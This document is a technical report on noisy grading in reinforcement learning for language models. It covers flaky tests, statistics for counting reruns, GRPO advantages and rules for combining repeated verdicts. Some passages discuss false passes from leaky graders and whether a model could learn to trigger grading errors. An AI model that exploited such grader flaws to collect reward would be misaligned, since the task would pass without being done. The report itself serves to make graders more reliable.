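# Repeated grading runs and rules for combining noisy reward verdicts in reinforcement learning

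## Why the same output can receive different verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, such as an answer to a mathematics problem or a patch for a faulty program, and a grader returns a verdict that determines its reward. A training algorithm then makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The grader can be a test suite, a script that compares a final answer with a stored one, or a second language model acting as judge. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that this method assumes the grader is correct. It usually also assumes that the grader is repeatable, but some graders return a different verdict when run again on the same output.

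Suppose a model writes a patch for a bug, and a test suite runs on that patch five times with nothing changed in between. Four runs pass and one fails. The patch could get a reward of 0.8, the share of runs that passed. It could also get full reward because most runs passed, or zero because a sound patch should never fail. If training grades each output only once, the patch gets 1 or 0, depending on whether that one run happens to pass.

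### Where the variation comes from

Most coding graders follow SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repositories. The grader applies the patch to a snapshot of the repository and runs tests in a container, an isolated environment with its own software installed. Tests that failed before the patch must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. But the verdict also depends on the environment the tests run in. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists the container image, the program that fetches dependencies, the network, and the limits on processor, memory and time as factors.

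The same code can pass its tests in one run and fail them in another for several reasons. A suite that normally takes 55 seconds can exceed a 60-second limit on a busy machine. Parallel test workers can exceed their memory limit, as happened on four tasks from one JavaScript repository when Ding and colleagues capped memory at 8 gibibytes. A test that downloads a file can fail if the remote server doesn't respond. If one test leaves behind a file or database entry that makes another fail, a runner that shuffles its tests will sometimes run them in the order that causes the failure. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two threads or processes finishes first.

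The cause is often hard to find afterward. On one task in the Go programming language, Ding and colleagues saw the reference solution, the known correct patch supplied with the task, fail one of three identical runs because the program crashed on a missing object. The same crash had caused two model-written patches to be rejected, and the replay did not show what triggered it.

A model grader's verdicts also vary because, at any temperature above zero, it samples its words at random, so two runs on the same output can end in opposite verdicts. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, gives different outputs for the same input when the batch size changes, so its experiments used a fixed batch size of 128. Those experiments evaluated mathematics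 models, but a judge served the same way would have the same problem.

All this applies to reruns under one fixed setup. Rebuilding the image or cutting off the network slightly changes the grader, so its verdicts may shift and then stay consistent across later reruns. Ding and colleagues saw this on two tasks whose tests fetch a web address. The six offline reruns agreed with one another but disagreed with nine archived verdicts that had been recorded with network access.

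### Rerunning the grader and rerunning the agent

For a fixed output y and a fixed grading setup, let p(y) be the pass probability, the chance that one grading run passes y. The flake rate of y is the chance that one run disagrees with the grader's more frequent verdict, so it equals the smaller of p(y) and 1 − p(y). It ranges from 0, when every run gives the same verdict, to 0.5, when a pass and a fail are equally likely. Four passes in five runs suggest a p(y) of about 0.8 and a flake rate of about 0.2, though five runs give only rough estimates of both. A task's flake rate is the average flake rate of the outputs that the model produces for it.

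Rerunning the agent differs from regrading the same output because the model writes a new patch for the grader to examine. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 such attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The share of tasks solved in a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and some variation remained at temperature zero. Attempts on the same task diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. This variation comes mostly from the agent, and it could be large even if the grader always gave the same patch the same verdict.

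A little algebra separates the two. Let s be the average of p(y) over the outputs that the model samples for a task. A single verdict on a fresh output then has variance s(1 − s), and this splits exactly into two parts:

s(1 − s) = average of p(y)(1 − p(y)) + variance of p(y) across outputs

The first term is grader randomness and the second is difference among outputs. Suppose that on one task half the patches always pass and half always fail, while on another every patch passes half the time. Sampling new patches and grading each once gives a pass rate of about 50% on both tasks. Grading each patch twice distinguishes the tasks, because the two verdicts always agree on the first task and disagree half the time on the second.

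Much of the published work on noise in coding benchmarks is about the agent's run rather than the grading. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure settings change scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between leading models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, later used the same method to recalibrate their time, processor and memory limits, and they report fewer agent timeouts as a result. An agent that runs out of time submits a worse output or none, and repeated grading cannot recover the lost work.

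### What reruns cannot reveal

A false pass is a pass verdict on an incorrect output, and a false failure is a fail verdict on a correct one. Both depend on whether the output is correct, which p(y) does not measure. If the patch with four passes is correct, its one failure was false. If it is incorrect, the four passes were false. For example, the patch may contain a race that breaks the program one time in five, in which case the failure is accurate and the patch itself causes the verdicts to vary. More reruns would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Running the reference solution through the same grader helps more. If it also fails the same test sometimes, as it did in the Go case, suspicion shifts from the patch to the task.

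A grader that accepts a wrong patch on every run has a flake rate of zero, so it counts as perfectly stable. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker for mathematical answers that accepts any answer off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. Rerunning the checker would not reveal this error.

A wrong verdict is a random error if it can change when the grader runs again on the same output, and a systematic error if it returns on every rerun. Ding and colleagues demonstrated systematic errors with a rebuilt grader that works offline from a store of software packages chosen to suit the reference solution. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks they selected. Of 15 model-written patches that the official benchmark had accepted, the grader rejected six in all three runs because they needed package versions missing from the store. All six passed all three runs once the researchers added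 the packages. The researchers had picked the tasks to provoke this fault, so the rejection rate can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Detecting systematic error requires outputs whose correctness is already known. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the usual controls, in which the grader must accept every task's reference patch and reject an empty one before any agent starts. The grader accepted all 580 reference patches, but it also accepted one empty patch, so the experimenters removed that task. The offline grader above would have passed the reference control. These controls also reveal little about partial or plausible wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks for false passes among such answers, measuring them for each task in a deployed test suite before training starts.

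*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors differently from this report, which matters for reading its results. The paper calls an error random if, given whether the output is correct, the error does not depend on the task or the output, and systematic if it does. It uses this definition to study whether the model can learn to trigger the error. This report classifies errors by what a rerun can change, so the two definitions can disagree. A time limit that sometimes fails slow but correct programs is systematic in the paper's sense, because the model could learn to write faster code, yet the verdict may change on the next run. If an experimenter flips a reward by coin toss and stores the result, the error is random in the paper's sense, but rerunning the grader will not change the stored verdict.

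### Expected reward and the discrimination J

Averaging over many outputs gives a grader two error rates. The false-pass rate is the average of p(y) over incorrect outputs, and the false-failure rate is the average of 1 − p(y) over correct ones. Write truth = 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected reward r is then a straight line in the truth:

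E[r | truth] = false-pass rate + J × truth, where J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

The average reward is the false-pass rate for an incorrect output and 1 minus the false-failure rate for a correct one. J is the gap between these two averages. With a false-pass rate of 0.05 and a false-failure rate of 0.20, incorrect outputs average 0.05 and correct ones average 0.80, so J is 0.75.

The discrimination, J, is therefore the expected reward for a correct output minus that for an incorrect one. Statisticians call it Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) interprets J = 1 as a perfect grader, J = 0 as one that passes correct and incorrect outputs equally often and so provides no information, and J < 0 as one that favours incorrect outputs.

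Cai and colleagues' formula assumes that error rates depend only on whether the output is correct, not on the task or the style of answer. They acknowledge that real graders violate this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge pass more incorrect outputs. The rates are then averages. J also does not distinguish errors that vary between runs from errors that repeat, a difference that reruns can reveal. One grader may reject each correct output in one run out of five, while another always rejects the same fifth of correct outputs and accepts the rest. Both have a false-failure rate of 0.20, but rerunning can help only with the first grader's errors.

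### From rewards to advantages

Training algorithms of the kind considered here do not use a reward as it stands. They compare it with the rewards of other outputs for the same task. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), whose developers wanted to avoid training a second large model just to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of outputs, called rollouts, for one task and grades each. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

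A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The result, A_i, is the group-relative advantage of rollout i. Training makes the rollout more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take eight rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), here 0.433, and dividing by it gives about +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. The eight advantages sum to zero. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the result depends on which convention for the standard deviation the software follows; the version that divides by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator so that it never reaches zero.)

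If one of the two passing rollouts is the patch from the opening example, and a single grading run happens to fail it, only one pass remains and all eight advantages change. The patch drops from +1.73 to −0.38, the other passing rollout rises from +1.73 to +2.65, and the six failures rise from −0.58 to −0.38.

| Passes among 8 | Standard deviation | GRPO: pass / failure | Without the division: pass / failure |
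|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | all zero | all zero |

The last column shows Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It keeps the subtraction but drops the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues argue that the standard deviation is small when a task is very easy or very hard, so dividing by it gives such tasks extra weight. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division of each rollout's loss by the rollout's length, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers.

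*What Broke & Why* (2026) says the formula "shouts loudest" when a group is split seven to one, which is true of single advantages, as the table shows, but less true of the update as a whole. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with 0/1 rewards the GRPO update for one task equals the standard deviation times a fixed contrast between passing and failing rollouts. Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the update equals the standard deviation squared times the same contrast. If the contrast is equal, an evenly split group therefore produces the largest update under either method. The division gives lopsided groups more relative weight, so a group with one pass in eight produces an update 66% as large as an even split's under GRPO, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO.

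Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how J affects the signal. Subtracting the mean removes the false-pass rate, which raises every rollout's expected reward equally, and leaves the signal scaled by J. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact only without dividing by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, Rad and colleagues find that the expected gap is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, and grading errors change that standard deviation too.

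A group is uniform if all its rollouts have the same reward. Every advantage in it is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the task at that step. If each rollout passes independently with probability s, a group of eight is uniform with probability s⁸ + (1 − s)⁸, which is under 1% at s = 0.5 but 66% at s = 0.05. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of uniform groups at 44%. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, presents a training method that discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. This requires extra generation but keeps the number of useful tasks per update constant.

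### Four rules for several verdicts

All of these formulas take one reward per rollout. When a grader has run k times on the same output, a rule has to reduce k verdicts to that one number:

- Mean rule: the reward is the fraction of the k runs that pass.
- Majority rule: the reward is 1 if more than half of the k runs pass, otherwise 0.
- Worst-of-k rule: the reward is 1 only if all k runs pass; where the grader returns scores, it is the lowest score.
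- Best-of-k rule: the reward is 1 if any of the k runs passes.

A patch that passes four of five grading runs earns 0.8 under the mean, 1 under majority vote, 0 if every run must pass, and 1 under best-of-k. Systems often use best-of-k unintentionally, through a script that retries a failed test until it passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts such retries only where the record shows that the output and the grader were identical across attempts and the environment differed. It also calls for logging every attempt, so that a pass on the fourth try can be distinguished from a pass on the first.

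## Theory: how many reruns an estimate needs

All four rules for combining verdicts can use extra grading runs. Whether those runs are worthwhile depends on how often repeated runs give different verdicts, and measuring that also takes reruns. A handful may be enough to notice that a task flakes. Showing that its flake rate is below 5% takes about 60 reruns, and estimating the rate as 5% plus or minus 2 percentage points takes more than 450.

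The simplest formulas apply to one fixed output under one grading setup. They also assume that runs are independent, meaning that a failure in one run doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. Reruns on a single machine often violate this assumption, which makes the counts below too low.

### Noticing that an output flakes

All n verdicts agree if every run passes, which has probability pⁿ, or if every run fails, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rest is the chance of noticing:

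chance of at least one disagreement in n runs = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a flake rate of 5%, the chance that three runs don't all give the same verdict is 1 − 0.857 − 0.0001, or about 14%. Even an output that passes half the time gets three matching verdicts a quarter of the time. The table gives chances calculated from the formula.

| Flake rate | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
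| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 48% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Some grading runs end without a verdict, for example when the test runner skips the test. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, extend the formula to cover this. If P is the chance of a pass and F the chance of a failure or error, the chance of noticing flakiness in n runs becomes 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ − (1 − F)ⁿ + (1 − P − F)ⁿ. The last term corrects for subtracting twice the case in which every run is skipped. Earlier studies based their rerun counts on the first run whose verdict differed from the previous ones. Gruber and colleagues compute P and F from all the runs instead, arguing that the earlier method relies on a single lucky or unlucky event and ignores every later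 verdict.

Checking a verdict that already looks suspicious takes far fewer reruns. If an output fails one run in 20 and has just failed, a single rerun has a 95% chance of passing and revealing the disagreement. If it has just passed, 59 more runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An audit that reruns only failures therefore needs few reruns per output, but it won't find outputs that passed by luck.

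### Bounding the rate after clean runs

A long series of matching verdicts limits how large the flake rate can plausibly be. Suppose a reference solution passes all n runs. If its chance of failing a run were f, this would happen with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of f at which that probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any f above the limit would produce n clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 clean runs, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is still high after a few clean runs, at 63% after three, 45% after five and 26% after ten.

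The formula treats only failures as flakes, which suits a reference solution. For an output that might flake in either direction, the left side gains a second term, fⁿ, which matters only when n is small. A grader that passes or fails outputs by coin toss gives five matching verdicts in a row 6% of the time, so ruling out such a grader at the 95% level takes six matching verdicts.

Allowing one failure also increases the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5%, from 59 to 93.

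The n in the formula must count independent units, which are not always grading runs. Ding and colleagues ran an offline grading option three times on each of 59 accepted patches whose grading configuration it changed, and it rejected none. They count 59 patches, not 177 runs, and get an upper limit of 4.95% on the share of such patches that the option would reject. Getting below 3% would have required 99 patches. The 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks. If the tasks are the independent units, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. More reruns of the same patches would not have lowered either limit.

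### Estimating the rate precisely

Once flakes do turn up, the usual summary is a 95% confidence interval, computed by a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version takes the observed share of flakes, f̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

f̂ ± 1.96 × √(f̂(1 − f̂)/n)

Rearranged, it gives a planning formula for the number of runs:

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / margin²

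For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 runs. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 1,825. The planner has to guess f beforehand, and a larger f requires more runs. At f = 20%, a 2-point margin takes about 1,537 runs.

The textbook interval is good enough for planning but poor for reporting rare events. After zero flakes its width is zero, as though the grader were certainly stable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true rate. When that rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time at 591 runs but only 79.2% of the time at 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 runs, the interval around a single observed flake ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of experiments of that size produce exactly one flake.

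Two other intervals avoid this collapse. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, but computes the standard error from the candidate rate and not from the observed share. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[f̂ + z²/2n ± z√(f̂(1 − f̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a standard error. Its lower limit is the rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate that would produce a count at least as low 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but makes the interval wider. The equation for clean runs is the one-sided form of this interval with zero flakes.

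The patch from the opening example failed one run in five. For its chance of failing, the three methods give these calculated intervals:

| Method | 1 failure in 5 runs |
|---|---|
| Textbook | −15% to 55% |
| Wilson | 3.6% to 62.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 71.6% |

All three intervals include 50%, so five runs are not enough to show that the patch passes more often than it fails. With 23 failures in 456 runs, the Wilson interval is 3.4% to 7.5%, which is close to the planned margin but extends further above the estimate than below it. For 40 runs or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval that gives similar results.

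Small samples also bias the estimate. The natural measure of a flake rate is the share of runs that return the less common verdict. For an output that passes half the time, that share averages 25% over three runs and 31% over five, although the true flake rate is 50%. An audit with few reruns therefore understates the flake rate most for the least stable outputs.

Confidence intervals also help to plan how many runs it will take to see a flake again when its rate is uncertain. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues, 2025) uses the lower Wilson limit, since a rarer flake takes more runs to catch. If a test failed once in 10,000 runs, about 30,000 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing another failure at the observed rate, but about 169,000 would be needed at the lower limit of 0.00177%. For a test that failed 100 times in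 10,000 runs, using the lower limit raises the number only from 299 to 363.

### Stopping early with a sequential test

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the answer is clear early. But computing an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks favourable invalidates the 95% guarantee, because each look is another chance of a false result. Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows stopping after any run while controlling the false positive and false negative rates.

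The test needs two flake rates that would lead to different decisions. Take 1%, at which a team would keep a task, and 10%, at which it would repair the task, and allow a 5% chance of each mistake. After every run, the test adds the logarithm of how much more likely that verdict is under 10% than under 1%:

- A flake adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303.
- A clean run adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.0953.
- The test accepts 10% when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and accepts 1% when it reaches −2.944.

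By calculation, 31 clean runs in a row bring the total to −2.955, and the test accepts the lower rate. Accepting the higher rate takes at least two flakes, and two are enough if the second occurs by run 19. If only one flake appears and the test has not already stopped, it takes 56 clean runs to offset that flake and reach the lower boundary.

A fixed design with the same error limits needs 61 runs and accepts the 10% rate if three or more of them flake. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 37 runs on average when the true rate is 1%. This estimate is slightly low because it ignores how far the total overshoots a boundary on the last step.

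*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this test to whole agent runs, where each trial can be expensive, and the same formulas work for grading runs. The paper also uses a third outcome, "inconclusive", when the evidence does not settle the question. That label suits a task that reaches its rerun limit before either boundary. The test doesn't settle cases in the middle well, since a task with a true rate of about 4% is about equally likely to get either conclusion.

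### Pooling information across tasks

A training set may contain thousands of tasks. Grading each of 1,000 tasks 59 times takes 59,000 runs, and most of them would only confirm that stable tasks are stable. An alternative is to grade each task a few times and use the results from the other tasks to judge what its own results probably mean.

The standard tool is a Beta prior, a curve that describes how flake rates vary across tasks. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a record of a flakes and b clean runs that existed before testing began. After x flakes in n runs, the estimated rate is:

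(a + x) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(0.5, 9.5) prior has a mean of 5%. By calculation, it puts half of all tasks below 2.4% and one in 20 above 18.7%. It counts as ten earlier runs, so five new runs get one third of the weight:

| Flakes in 5 runs | Raw share | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5/15 = 3.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.5/15 = 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.5/15 = 16.7% |

The prior also narrows the uncertainty. After five runs with no flakes, the 95% upper limit on the flake rate is 12.6% with this prior and 45% without it. Nearly all of that gain comes from the other tasks, so the lower limit is reliable only to the extent that this task resembles them.

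The prior can be estimated from the rerun data. Suppose that five reruns on each of many tasks produce an average flake share of 5%, and that the shares have a variance of 0.01295. If every task had the same flake rate, the variance would be 0.05 × 0.95 / 5 = 0.0095, so the observed variance is about 1.364 times as large. For a Beta(a, b) prior and n reruns per task, this ratio equals 1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1), so a + b + 1 = 4/0.364, or about 11. The mean a/(a + b) is 0.05, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 9.5.

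The spread of flake rates across tasks is harder to estimate this way than the average, which is easy. Under the Beta(0.5, 9.5) prior, about 45 tasks in 1,000 would flake at least twice in five runs, compared with about 23 if every task had a rate of exactly 5%. With 50 tasks, the expected counts are roughly two and one, which are too close to tell the two cases apart.

Even a well-fitted prior can give poor estimates for individual tasks. A task with a true flake rate of 40% will typically flake twice in five runs, but the prior will pull its estimate down to 16.7%. The problem is worse when the tasks fall into distinct groups. Kim and colleagues found failure rates in two clusters, one mostly at or below 0.1% and another above 10%. A single Beta prior would fit such data badly and pull estimates toward the gap between the clusters. Separate priors for tasks with and without network access,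 or for different test frameworks, would be safer.

*Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) gives a reason to fit a separate prior for each test framework. Facebook's engineers measured the flakiness of the simplest possible test in each framework, a level that improving a test cannot reduce. It was well below 1% for unit tests but reached 10% in some frameworks for end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole product. A single prior fitted to both would overestimate flakiness in unit tests and underestimate it in end-to-end tests.

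Facebook's own score is fitted separately for each test, using results that its continuous integration system already produces, so it needs no additional runs. For each test, the model estimates the chance that the code or its surroundings are in a bad state and the chance of a failure in a good state. Only the second counts as flakiness, so a test that fails every time during a faulty configuration change keeps a score near zero. The score comes with a full probability distribution, and a wide distribution means that the test needs more results. This works for a regression test with a long history, but pooling helps most for a new training task, which has no history.

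### Which outputs to rerun

Everything so far measures a grader's verdicts on particular outputs, so the choice of outputs determines which errors can appear. The usual choice is the reference solution. If it is correct, every failure is a false failure, and no human needs to inspect the failures. But rerunning the grader on a correct solution can never reveal a false pass.

Finding false passes requires rerunning outputs that are known to be wrong, such as an empty patch or, better, a plausible wrong one. The patches that Ding and colleagues reran included one that the official benchmark had marked as unresolved. It failed eight of nine runs and passed the other, though the configurations did not differ for that task. If the official label is right, this was a random false pass, and rerunning the reference solution would not have found it.

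The labels need checking first. Of the 112 officially unresolved patches in the main part of that study, nine passed every run, and the researchers did not establish why. Counting these nine as false passes would assume that the official verdict was right and the new verdicts were wrong.

The third source is the outputs of the policy, the model being trained. These can flake on tasks where the reference solution never does. A correct patch that runs more slowly than the reference may exceed the time limit on a busy machine, and a model's patch may start threads or depend on an ordering that the reference avoids. Because these outputs receive the rewards, they give the most relevant flake rate. They also change as the model learns, so a measurement made before training can go out of date. Their drawback is that nobody knows in advance which ones are correct.

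With a fixed number of grading runs, it is usually better to grade many outputs twice than a few outputs many times. Suppose one output in ten passes half the time and the rest never flake, for a task flake rate of 5%. Grading four outputs 100 times each has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of including no unstable output, in which case the 400 runs would reveal no flakiness. Grading 200 outputs twice each also takes 400 runs, but it should produce about ten disagreements, and the chance of seeing none is below 0.01%.

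Grading each output twice lets us estimate the average of 2p(1 − p), the chance that two verdicts disagree, where p is an output's chance of passing. Half of that is close to the flake rate when flakes are rare. For an output that passes half the time, though, half the chance of disagreement is 25%, while the true flake rate is 50%. Further reruns on the outputs whose verdicts disagreed show which ones flake heavily.

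### Why reruns on one machine count for less

Reruns are correlated when they share a cause of failure. If a machine is short of memory, the first run may fail and so may the nine after it. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two of k verdicts on the same output. It is 0 for independent runs and 1 if all of them always agree. The variance of the average verdict is then:

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

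Independent runs would give p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

effective runs = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Runs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

As k grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, reruns under the same conditions can never be equivalent to more than ten independent runs.

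Runs on one machine within the same hour share many conditions. Kim and colleagues list machine state, warm file caches, changes in processor speed, the scheduler, dependency downloads and competing jobs. Facebook makes retries even more alike by using the same configuration and service versions for each attempt. This helps separate flakiness from outside changes, but it also means the retries provide little information about how the verdict would vary under other conditions.

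Correlation makes the limit after clean runs even less reliable, because the effective number of runs describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a long clean streak. Suppose the grader works perfectly except in one machine-hour out of 20, when every run fails, so the overall failure rate is 5%. If 59 runs share a machine-hour, they are all clean 95% of the time, and the formula then wrongly reports a rate below 5%. If each run takes place in a separately chosen machine-hour, all 59 are clean only 4.8% of the time, as the formula assumes.

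Spreading reruns over different machines and times reduces the information lost to correlation between them. Gruber and colleagues noticed that failures caused by test infrastructure often arrived in bulk, with every run on one machine failing for a short period. They divided 200 runs into ten batches of 20, ran each batch without interruption on one machine, and spread the batches over different machines and several hours. If a test's verdict changed only between batches, they attributed the change to the infrastructure. If the correlation ρ is 0.5 within a batch and zero between batches, the ten batches are worth about 19 independent runs, while 200 runs in one batch would be worth about two. Comparing batches also allows an estimate of ρ, since the variance of pass rates across batches of size m is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all runs were independent.

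Reruns spread over idle machines still miss failures that occur only under load. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, describe a test that sleeps for one second and then checks that the measured time is within 10 milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine but failed 6 of 100 when the researchers loaded the processor. The 100 passes support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, but only for an idle machine. A training system that grades many rollouts in parallel is rarely idle, so reruns should be done under the same load as grading during training.

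## Theory: false passes, false failures and cost under each rule

A rule for combining verdicts changes an output's chance of reward. With three runs, an output that passes 80% of the time gets full reward about 90% of the time under majority vote, but only 51% of the time under worst-of-3. Raising the chance of reward helps if the output is correct and hurts if it is wrong. Across many outputs, the better rule depends mostly on whether the grader more often passes wrong outputs or fails correct ones.

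### The chance of reward under each rule

Suppose k independent runs grade the same output, and each passes with probability p. Under the mean rule, the expected reward is p for any k, and extra runs only reduce the variance. Worst-of-k gives the reward only if every run passes, which has probability pᵏ. Best-of-k gives the reward unless every run fails, so the probability of reward is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

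For the majority rule, we add the probabilities of all outcomes with more passes than failures. With three runs, all three pass with probability p³. Two pass and one fails with probability 3p²(1 − p), because the failure can come first, second or third. The sum is 3p² − 2p³.

| Rule | Expected reward for k runs | For 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | p |
| Majority | sum of C(k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ over all i above k/2 | 3p² − 2p³ |
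| Worst-of-k | pᵏ | p³ |
| Best-of-k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 1 − (1 − p)³ |

Here C(k, i) is the number of orders in which i passes can occur among k runs.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) derived the two-out-of-three formula in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, for computers with three copies of each part and a circuit that outputs whatever at least two copies agree on. If each run is wrong with a small probability f, the vote is wrong with probability close to 3f², so an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

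Ties are possible only when k is even. The majority rule as defined here requires more than half the runs to pass, so a tie earns no reward and a majority of two is the same as worst-of-2. With four runs, the rule requires three passes, which is stricter than two out of three. An output with p = 0.95 then fails 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for three runs. Giving tied outputs a reward of 0.5 removes this extra strictness, but also the benefit of the extra run. The expected reward is then p for two runs, as for one, and the same for four runs as for three.

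Scores can be combined in the same ways, though Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, prefer voting for disease-severity grades because most statisticians object to averaging ordinal categories. But averaging separates outputs more finely. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), a judge scored four responses from 1 to 10, and averaging eight scores per response instead of using one reduced the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%.

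### A test suite that often fails correct outputs

This example uses a test suite with 5% false failures and 2% false passes. It assumes that every correct output passes with probability 0.95 and every incorrect one with probability 0.02, so all errors are random. With these probabilities, the formulas give the following error rates. For the mean rule, the rates are the average reward that correct outputs lose and the average reward that incorrect outputs receive.

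| Rule | False failures | False passes | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 2% | 0.930 |
| Mean of 3 or 5 | 5% | 2% | 0.930 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 0.992 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0.999 |
| Worst-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 0.857 |
| Worst-of-5 | 22.6% | below 0.0001% | 0.774 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.01% | 5.9% | 0.941 |
| Best-of-5 | below 0.0001% | 9.6% | 0.904 |

The majority rule reduces both errors, and most of the gain comes from using three runs. Worst-of-3 nearly eliminates false passes, but there were few to begin with, and it almost triples false failures, so its J is lower than a single run's. Best-of-3 is slightly better than one run because false failures are this suite's more common error and retries correct them. With best-of-5, the added false passes outweigh that gain.

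The mean rule leaves J unchanged for any k, but averaging more runs makes the reward less noisy. For a correct output, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.218 with one run to 0.126 with three. One false failure among three runs lowers the output's reward by a third, whereas with a single run it reduces the reward to zero.

### A judge that often passes incorrect outputs

A lenient judge might have 2% false failures and 30% false passes. We again assume that the errors are random and that all outputs of the same kind have the same pass probability.

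| Rule | False failures | False passes | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, or the mean | 2% | 30% | 0.680 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.12% | 21.6% | 0.783 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.008% | 16.3% | 0.837 |
| Worst-of-3 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 0.914 |
| Worst-of-5 | 9.6% | 0.24% | 0.901 |
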